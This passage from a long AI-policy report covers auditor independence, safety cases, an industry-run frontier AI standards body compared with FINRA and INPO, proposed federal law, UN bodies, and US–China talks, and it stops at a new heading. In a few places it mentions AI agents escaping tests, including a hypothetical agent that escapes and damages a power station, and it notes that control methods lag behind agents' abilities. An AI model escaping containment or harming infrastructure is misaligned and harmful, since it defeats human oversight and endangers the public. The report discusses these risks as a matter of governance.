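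Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover a proper audit. A separate technical team repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, the auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately.

Under the old system, suspiciously many readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories they audited then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

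Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted better people. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements.

This evidence makes California's payment rule look inadequate. The signed SB 813 lets developers pay auditors market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In Gujarat, auditors had a reason to report favourably even without a bonus, because the factory could hire someone else the next year. Yearly audits in Illinois will create the same worry for auditors who want to keep a client. An earlier version of SB 813 ruled out "financial" dependence on the company under assessment, but the signed text mentions only operational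 and management dependence.

### Few developers and few auditors

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and enough auditors to make random assignment meaningful. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and very few organisations could audit them well. If auditors were assigned at random from a pool of three, a developer could guess its next auditor correctly a third of the time. An auditor with four equally valuable clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

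Repeating the measurements would also be harder. The technical team in Gujarat could put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a numerical limit. Two competent teams testing the same frontier model can get different results because one used better tools or more computing power. The second team would also need access to the same confidential information as the first. With so few organisations, an auditor might later have its own work checked by the one it is checking now, which would give both a reason to be lenient.

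The Gujarati factories also faced a regulator that could penalise or close them if an honest reading was above the limit, so accurate audits gave them a reason to pollute less. An honest report that a model is dangerous may have no such consequence in a state that sets no limit on how dangerous a model can be. Better auditors would therefore probably improve the information that outsiders get, but they might not improve developers' behaviour nearly as much as they improved the factories' behaviour in Gujarat.

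Random assignment is probably the least important part to copy. A regulator could collect a levy from developers and appoint an auditor for each one, for a fixed term of perhaps three years that the developer couldn't end. The regulator could then have a government institute or a foreign evaluator repeat a sample of the auditor's work. The auditor would still want a good relationship with the developer, but wouldn't lose next year's contract for writing an unwelcome report.

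Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would not meet that condition, because Anthropic pays for it. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies.

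Past or future employment with a developer can compromise an auditor as easily as fees can. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final digest contains neither period, so an auditor could apply for a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends. But a long ban would shrink the pool of qualified auditors, because many of the people who understand how developers train frontier models have worked for one. A one-year wait for the lead auditor, with public disclosure for the rest of the team, might be a tolerable compromise.

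### Auditing a safety case

Auditors can examine a company's reasoning as well as its records if the company sets out that reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, later adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

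A developer might claim that releasing a model won't significantly increase the risk of attacks on power grids. It could break this into smaller claims: the model fails at the hardest steps of an attack, filters block most requests for help, and staff would notice and stop a determined attacker. Each claim needs evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it.

The auditor can challenge any part of this argument. The model may have failed the hard steps only because the testers gave it poor tools. The filters may work in English but not in Thai. The staff responsible for noticing attackers may work only during the day. Even if every smaller claim is true, together they may not support the main one, perhaps because the developer never considered the possibility that someone could steal the weights.

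Feakins and colleagues think that most safety cases for frontier AI so far use the engineering term without following enough of the engineering method. In their account, engineers develop the case from the start of a project until the system is retired, and change the design when the argument fails, whereas writers on frontier AI mostly propose assembling it shortly before release from tests that found no problem. A jet engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. They also criticise a published template for a cyber safety case that places evidence directly under a claim, with no argument connecting them.

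A bad safety case can be worse than none because people who trust it stop looking for hazards. Engineers call this "paper safety". In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case, and an independent adviser had endorsed it. A government-commissioned review in 2009 found that the manufacturer had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved, and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. The review also found that the adviser had not properly checked the work.

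Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection to safety cases for frontier AI from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He worries about how safety cases affect people's thinking, and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. A company that has to argue that its model is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is. An auditor can correct some of this bias by writing the strongest case against release and asking the company to answer it, but the auditor needs enough independence to argue that case in earnest.

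### Can audits come before agreed criteria?

Critics can fairly object that audits of frontier developers will give false comfort until there are agreed criteria. An auditor may confirm only that a company kept its own lenient promises, but customers and politicians will think that independent experts have approved its models. Even financial auditors have this problem, despite detailed standards and a century of practice. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent gap in expectations, where the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less.

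They reply to part of this. They accept that audits need meaningful standards and warn against box-ticking, but argue that early habits of access, testing and disclosure will shape what later laws can realistically require. Someone with no access to a frontier developer is unlikely to write a good rule about how it should approve internal models. After five audits, the same person would know which records companies keep, which tests they skip when busy, and which promises are too vague to check.

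The history of accounting gives both sides some support. American companies published audited accounts for decades before the profession began to write common accounting principles in the 1930s, and auditors' experience helped it to write them. But the work became urgent only after the 1929 crash, and until then investors relied on accounts that were hard to compare and sometimes misleading. It would be much better to develop common standards for AI before a comparable crisis.

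I think the reply holds for findings of fact but not for general verdicts. An auditor doesn't need an agreed limit on cyberattack ability to report that a developer tested 11 of its 14 models before staff used them, and that staff used the other three for up to nine days before testing. Readers can judge that, and a legislator can use it to write a rule. But they would learn very little from a statement that the developer "passed an independent safety audit", and it might do harm. The same would be true of a bare pass from the outside auditors promised under the White House accord.

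Early audit reports should therefore name the criteria and who wrote them, state the level of assurance, and list the models and records the auditor didn't examine. Illinois developers will have to publish redacted reports once their audits begin in 2028. The critics will have been right if the redactions remove those details and leave only a favourable opinion.

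## An industry-run regulator for frontier AI

Illinois and California let each developer choose and pay its own auditor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry-run body that would set safety rules for all its members. Lawyers call this a self-regulatory organisation. The three companies are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States.

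### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit company that gets most of its power from federal law. A firm that trades shares for the American public has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator. With few exceptions, the firm also has to join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms.

FINRA writes rules on subjects such as advertising and what a broker must find out about customers before advising them. It files each new rule with the SEC, which asks for public comments and can reject the rule. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested rule. FINRA also enforces federal securities laws.

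FINRA's examiners visit every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. They can demand records and testimony, and a broker who refuses can be permanently barred from the industry. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and expulsion usually ends the firm's business with the public. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, about 6% of the company's revenue in the previous year.

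A firm that disputes a penalty can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2024, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The ruling was based on the US Constitution's limits on how much power a private body can use without government supervision.

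Members pay for FINRA through fees on their revenue, staff and trading. They also elect some of the board, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it.

### From Hassabis's essay to the Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a regulator for frontier AI on 14 July 2026, a month after the government directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models. The US government would back the body and the industry would fund it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. It would test frontier models for cyber, biological and deception risks, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United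 States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the idea within a day. The administration was already considering something similar. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg article republished by Claims Journal, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but the president hadn't seen it. Nobody had settled what the tests would be, who would pay, or what the SEC would do. The SEC's role is odd because the commission, whose expertise is in what companies tell investors, knows very little about whether a model can help make a pathogen.

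According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Donald Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies went ahead without the government.

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* revealed the three companies' talks in September, and OpenAI confirmed them on 15 September. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises the details that emerged later that month. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, with no government oversight. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and were considering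 well-known people for chief executive.

The Authority's status in early December is uncertain. A claim that it launched in October has no reliable confirmation. On 3 December the companies that signed the White House accord chose to coordinate their work through the existing Frontier Model Forum, which would be a strange choice if the Authority were already running.

### The nuclear operators' alternative

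American nuclear companies created a different kind of industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies visits each plant to watch people work and look for bad habits. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating.

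INPO can't fine anybody. Its influence comes partly from embarrassment, because chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. It also comes from money, since the industry's mutual insurer requires membership and uses the ratings to help set premiums. In addition, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, can shut a plant.

Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much the NRC matters. INPO criticised its management for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top two executives soon left. Reactors across the country became more reliable after the 1979 accident. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. But the NRC also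 tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO deserves only part of the credit.

INPO had an advantage that an AI body would lack, because most electricity companies in 1979 were regional monopolies and lost nothing by telling each other how to run a reactor safely. They also feared that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. Frontier developers have the same fear, but they compete for the same customers, and a developer that explains how it prevents its agents from escaping a test may reveal something about how it trains them.

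| | FINRA | INPO | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Insurer requires it | Voluntary at first, then a pass needed for US release | Not announced |
| Rules | Its own, with SEC approval, plus federal law | Its own performance standards | Tests developed with government agencies and laboratories | Testing, incident reports, certifying auditors |
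| Inspection | At least every four years | About every two years | Up to 30 days before release | Not announced |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Bad ratings, dearer insurance, peer pressure | Eventually, no release in the US | Not announced |
| Appeals | Internal council, SEC, courts | No equivalent of FINRA's | Unclear | Not announced |
| Funding | Members' fees | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Presumably members |
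| Board | Majority from outside the industry | Mostly industry executives | Majority of independent experts | Not announced |
| Government's role | SEC supervises it | NRC separately regulates the same plants | Federal oversight | None planned |

### What the Authority could enforce

Members could sign a contract that lets the Authority fine them. But membership is voluntary, so a company will resign rather than pay a fine larger than its membership is worth. In the earlier example, a developer gained €1 billion by skipping tests and launching six months early. If membership is worth €200 million to that developer, including the embarrassment it avoids by staying, the Authority could collect at most €200 million, which is too little to deter it.

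Expulsion is also a much weaker threat than at FINRA. An expelled broker loses its business, whereas an expelled AI developer might lose only a credential. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset", which is true for a company trying to establish itself but less so for one with hundreds of millions of users. Expulsion would matter more if insurers, cloud companies or government buyers dealt only with members, as the nuclear insurer does.

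*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a related criticism of the evaluators Anthropic has let into its offices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that banks take notice of supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties.

### Five questions from the Council on Foreign Relations

The Council on Foreign Relations published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* in July, when the plan still included the SEC. Two of its three authors are former chief AI officials at the NSA and NIST. They considered a body like FINRA a reasonable choice but thought its success would depend on the answers to five questions.

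They worry most about independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to a lot of bad debt. FINRA's outside majority is meant to prevent this kind of influence, but the authors warn of "composition drift", in which the outside members gradually acquire interests of their own.

National security is a harder problem than anything FINRA has faced. An AI tester's findings would include secrets, and its early access to every leading model would attract spies. Dangerous abilities could go unexamined if intelligence agencies stayed out, but the body would become a branch of those agencies if they controlled it too closely.

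Allies may not accept international standards written by an American industry body, and the public may not trust a body that ignores jobs and privacy. The body would also need guaranteed access to models and to scarce experts. Even with both, it would have to rely on measurement methods that are still unsettled.

The authors would separate three jobs: defining what counts as "safe" and "tested", providing shared testing equipment, and evaluation. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the definitions, while companies would pay for the equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. This division is sensible because a company's money could do the most damage by influencing the definition of "safe". The Standards Authority seems likely to do the opposite, with AI companies paying a single body to write the standards and certify the auditors.

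### What financial failures suggest

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it is backed by nearly a century of securities law and overseen by a government agency, the SEC. They cite Graham Steele, a former Treasury official and a fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, who would accept self-regulation as a small part of a larger system but not as a replacement for one. They also cite Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules. The group sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's help, and expects an AI version without a government agency to do worse.

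The history of finance supports them. In 2004 the SEC began a supervision programme that large investment banks could join or leave voluntarily. Five joined, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which both collapsed in 2008. The SEC's chairman closed the programme that September, saying it was clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He considered the banks' freedom to opt out a basic flaw. The Standards Authority would have the same flaw, and it would also lack the supervision by government staff that the SEC programme had.

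FINRA has missed serious wrongdoing too. A review it commissioned found that its predecessor received credible warnings about Allen Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. His fraud eventually reached about $7 billion. But the SEC, despite its legal powers, failed to act on repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's much larger fraud. Strong enforcement therefore needs a government supervisor, but that supervisor won't be very effective without people who understand the business.

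### The case for letting industry do it

The best argument for an industry body is that it would understand the business. Most people who can test frontier models work for the companies that build them. The US government pays most of its staff less than $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn many times that, and a private body could pay more than the government does. Hassabis, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), wrote that funding would need to be "substantial" and come mostly from industry, to attract talent and pay for computing power.

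An industry-run regulator can also act faster than a government. The nuclear industry set up INPO within a year of the accident that prompted it, while the US Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law. Three companies could agree on a common form for reporting incidents in a few weeks and revise it after the next incident without new legislation.

The argument about money is weaker, because an industry can pay for a regulator without running it. The NRC gets most of its budget from fees it charges nuclear companies, and the companies can't withhold the fees if they dislike its inspectors. A law could charge AI developers in the same way and let the agency pay competitive salaries. So the strongest case for the Standards Authority is that it could exist before such a law passes. It could develop test methods and train auditors, and a public regulator could later take over whatever worked.

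### Competition law

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that restrain trade, and an agreement between three AI companies about when a model may go on sale could look like one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) leads with the same accusation.

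Standards bodies have no general immunity from competition law. In 1988, the US Supreme Court held that makers of steel conduit (the tubes that protect electrical wiring) could be liable under that law for packing a standards meeting with new members who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. Developers of closed models could do something similar by agreeing on a test that models with downloadable weights can't pass, and calling it a safety measure.

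Government supervision reduces this risk. Courts have excused many of the financial industry's rules from competition law because the SEC supervises them. But in 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut off two Texas dealers without a hearing. The Court did so partly because the SEC had no power to review that order. Without government oversight, the Standards Authority would lack much of this protection. Publishing a test method should be fairly safe, but collectively refusing to deal with a company that fails the test would be much riskier, and the Authority would need that kind of sanction to have any force.

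### Amodei's case for a statute

Anthropic is helping to plan the Authority, but its chief executive thinks it won't be enough. Amodei had already argued in June for a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.
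- Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests.
- Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors.
- The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits before its safeguards had caught up.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic prefers a law mainly because one company dropping its voluntary commitments could be enough to endanger the public. This is a good reply to the speed argument, because a voluntary body can recruit careful companies quickly and still fail to stop the reckless one.

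Amodei would let states pass stricter rules, and companies that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan. It postponed the initial training of its next leading model from November to January, and it plans to try a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require.

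A draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to lawmakers was much weaker than Amodei's essay. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive after the draft leaked in October. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay their own evaluators. *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that a model could be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Until it publishes a new text, the essay is better evidence of what Amodei says he wants than of what his company will lobby for.

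Other critics doubt that the essay's proposals would work. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, told Business Standard that nobody can enforce a limit on capabilities without a way to measure them (*Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the plan but expects that a company could satisfy a duty to assess risks with a document that reveals little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026).

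Prospects for a federal law should improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Trump could still veto one, and California may act first. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes official recommendations that would let the state order a model shut down in an emergency and limit the computing power a company gives to AI systems doing AI research. The recommendations are not law, but the incoming governor has promised to pursue them.

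### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, opposes both the industry body and the statute. In August he called the FINRA plan a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He thought the proposed self-regulator would really be a new government agency that would delay every model and help China to win. In September he asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). But a company may be willing to slow down only if its rivals have to do the same.

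More specifically, he objects that the rules would favour large companies. On 17 October he posted that Anthropic's draft bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier AI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the point after Amodei's November essay. The leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes his example of a start-up that adapts an open model of that size and would presumably be subject to all the rules.

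Sacks is right about fixed costs. A $1 million audit is trivial for a large developer, but it would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $10 million a year. This is a reason to change the law's threshold, though, rather than to reject the law. California's SB 53, for example, has a higher threshold and reserves most of its duties for large developers. The drawback is that a small company with a very dangerous model would escape most of the rules.

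The Standards Authority could favour large companies more than a law would, because three of them are designing it. Small developers can at least lobby a legislature or challenge an agency in court.

### Developers in other countries

FINRA reaches foreign firms through the American market. A foreign broker that wants to deal directly with ordinary American customers generally has to register and follow the same rules as American brokers. Hassabis would take the same approach to AI and test every frontier model "no matter their country of origin". TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A law could bar developers who refused from serving American customers, but the Standards Authority, as planned, wouldn't have that power.

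Models with downloadable weights would be hard to regulate even with a law. Once a Chinese developer has published a model, anyone can copy it, so the government would have to regulate the American companies that host it or build products on it. That might keep an untested model out of most businesses, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from running it on a rented server abroad.

Other governments are more likely to rely on their own laws than on a body that American companies control. In November, Australia announced plans for a regulator that would cover every frontier AI company operating there, although Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government had not yet set thresholds or a starting date. A developer might then have to satisfy regulators in Australia, the EU and California separately. The Authority could save developers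 and regulators some work if those regulators accepted its test results, but they would have little reason to do so without a say in how it tests.

The nuclear industry extended peer review to other countries. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members include companies in the United States, Russia and China. Its teams review plants in all three countries but have no power to close them. The owner of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant was also a member, but before the 2011 accident the association's reviews largely left out plant design, including whether a plant could withstand a large tsunami.

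## United Nations bodies and intergovernmental negotiations

An industry body can recruit members abroad, as the nuclear operators did, but only governments can restrict what companies do in several countries at once. In early December 2026, governments were discussing frontier AI at the United Nations, in talks between the United States and China, in an organisation that China is founding, and in the G20 group of large economies. None of these channels can yet inspect a developer or stop it from releasing a model.

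### What the UN's main bodies can do

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly, so the Assembly can create a new body or adopt the text of a treaty without American or Chinese support. However, most of its resolutions are only recommendations, and a treaty binds only the countries that join it. In 2017, 122 countries voted at a UN conference for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. If a majority wrote a frontier AI treaty against the wishes of the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, those two countries could likewise decline to join.

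The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. A decision needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. In 2004 the Council ordered all countries to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It could also order countries to make AI developers report serious incidents, but the United States would probably veto this. At a Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

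France had called the meeting, and its foreign minister wanted countries to set the rules together within the UN and with companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also spoke. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) quotes his proposal to begin with narrow agreements that everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. Such a ban would be easier to agree on but might add little, because a 1972 convention already forbids countries from developing biological weapons. That convention has no inspectors because talks on verification collapsed in 2001. Amodei also suggested a way for states to check each other's commitments and a system for reporting incidents, which would achieve more but meet more resistance.

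### The Scientific Panel

In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. It limits both to non-military matters, which is a serious restriction for frontier AI because militaries and intelligence agencies are interested in models that can break into computers.

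The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call for nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff can't serve, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. The General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

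The AI panel's members write their reports themselves, and governments do not approve the text. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, government delegates go through the summary of each major report line by line and have to agree on it. That process is slow and can weaken the wording, but a government finds it harder to dismiss a text that it has approved.

The panel's first report came out in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, summarises its findings. The panel thinks policymakers need scientific evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. According to the report, the size of the software tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling agents lag behind. The report also says the United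 States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%.

The panel makes no policy recommendations. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, said that recommendations would politicise its work. In September it came close to making one when it called for new safeguards because the current ones were "unravelling", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

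A shared assessment is most useful to the many countries that have no AI institute. But if agents' abilities double every four months, they grow eightfold between one annual report and the next, so the panel's shorter briefs may be more useful to regulators than the main report. The panel also can't compel developers to give it evidence. When it published its first brief on 21 September, Secretary-General António Guterres could only encourage experts from frontier developers to engage with it, as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports.

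### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss AI but has no mandate to make binding rules. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call the Dialogue the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The agenda covered AI's opportunities, unequal access to AI, safety, and human rights and oversight.

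Six months of consultations had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access) first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments' priority is understandable, because a country without a large data centre may have little use for a rule about training frontier models. But it makes the Dialogue an unlikely place to agree on such a rule.

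The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adopting AI and economic growth. The European Union's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. The session produced no binding commitments, and the co-chairs said its success would depend on practical work rather than new declarations. Tanner and colleagues describe a later discussion in which several participants were fairly positive, partly because governments from poorer countries had been able to influence the debate. Others found the debate too abstract.

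The General Assembly is due to meet again on 15 December 2026, and the Dialogue's second session is in New York in May 2027. Before then, the co-chairs are supposed to look for common ground among governments on priorities for AI governance. The Dialogue's current mandate ends with that session, while the panel's runs for three years, so the panel could lose its main audience unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue. Guterres, who has strongly supported both, leaves office at the end of December 2026.

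### The September call for control

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement. The official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
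2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

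The official launch list has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Press counts differ, partly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and partly because the statement stayed open to other leaders. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not on the launch list.

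The first request is for companies to make testing mandatory, but a test is mandatory only if someone other than the company can require it. The signatories could impose such a requirement in their own countries through legislation, and the European Commission already has some of the necessary powers under the AI Act. The third request is more ambitious, though it only asks states to "explore" an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

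Støre said he was responding to AI companies' own worries about their systems, and he compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Singapore's prime minister said safeguards needed international cooperation because the risks cross borders. Australia, another signatory, had recently experienced such a risk in the Medicare breach.

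Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the signatories have misunderstood the problem, because society is losing control of the companies rather than of the technology. He says a global agreement would take years, whereas the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws now, including those against hacking. He thinks the recklessness would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

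He is right that governments shouldn't wait for a treaty before using the powers they have. The European Commission, for example, can enforce the AI Act while it negotiates. But his plan relies heavily on the American government, which has little interest in it, and prosecuting a company after an attack may be too late if the attack is bad enough.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries set up a hotline to warn each other of high-risk AI incidents, but they did not agree on limits for either country's developers.

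Trump said he stopped there because the United States was ahead, and "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", The Irish Times reports. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that he told the UN Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", and that he had vowed a few days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. These objections are separate, because a country could keep its technical secrets and still accept a common test, and it could accept a treaty with China while refusing to give the UN any authority.

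China's stated position is more favourable to the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should agree early to a consensus-based global framework to preserve peace and security. Yet Beijing did not sign the September call, and its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal to slow AI development as fearmongering. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), an opinion article, explains that China might resist a slowdown because it is catching up in AI and adding electricity supply faster than the United States, so a pause now would limit it just as its advantages grow. Amodei's proposal also came with tighter controls on exports to China and an explicit wish to keep democracies ahead, so Beijing was unlikely to welcome it.

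The hotline could still prevent a disaster. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and damages a Chinese power station. Beijing might mistake this for a US military attack, and a quick call from Washington could correct the error. But Washington would first have to know what the agent had done, and OpenAI took weeks to discover the Medicare breach. Beijing would also have to take the call. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

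### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

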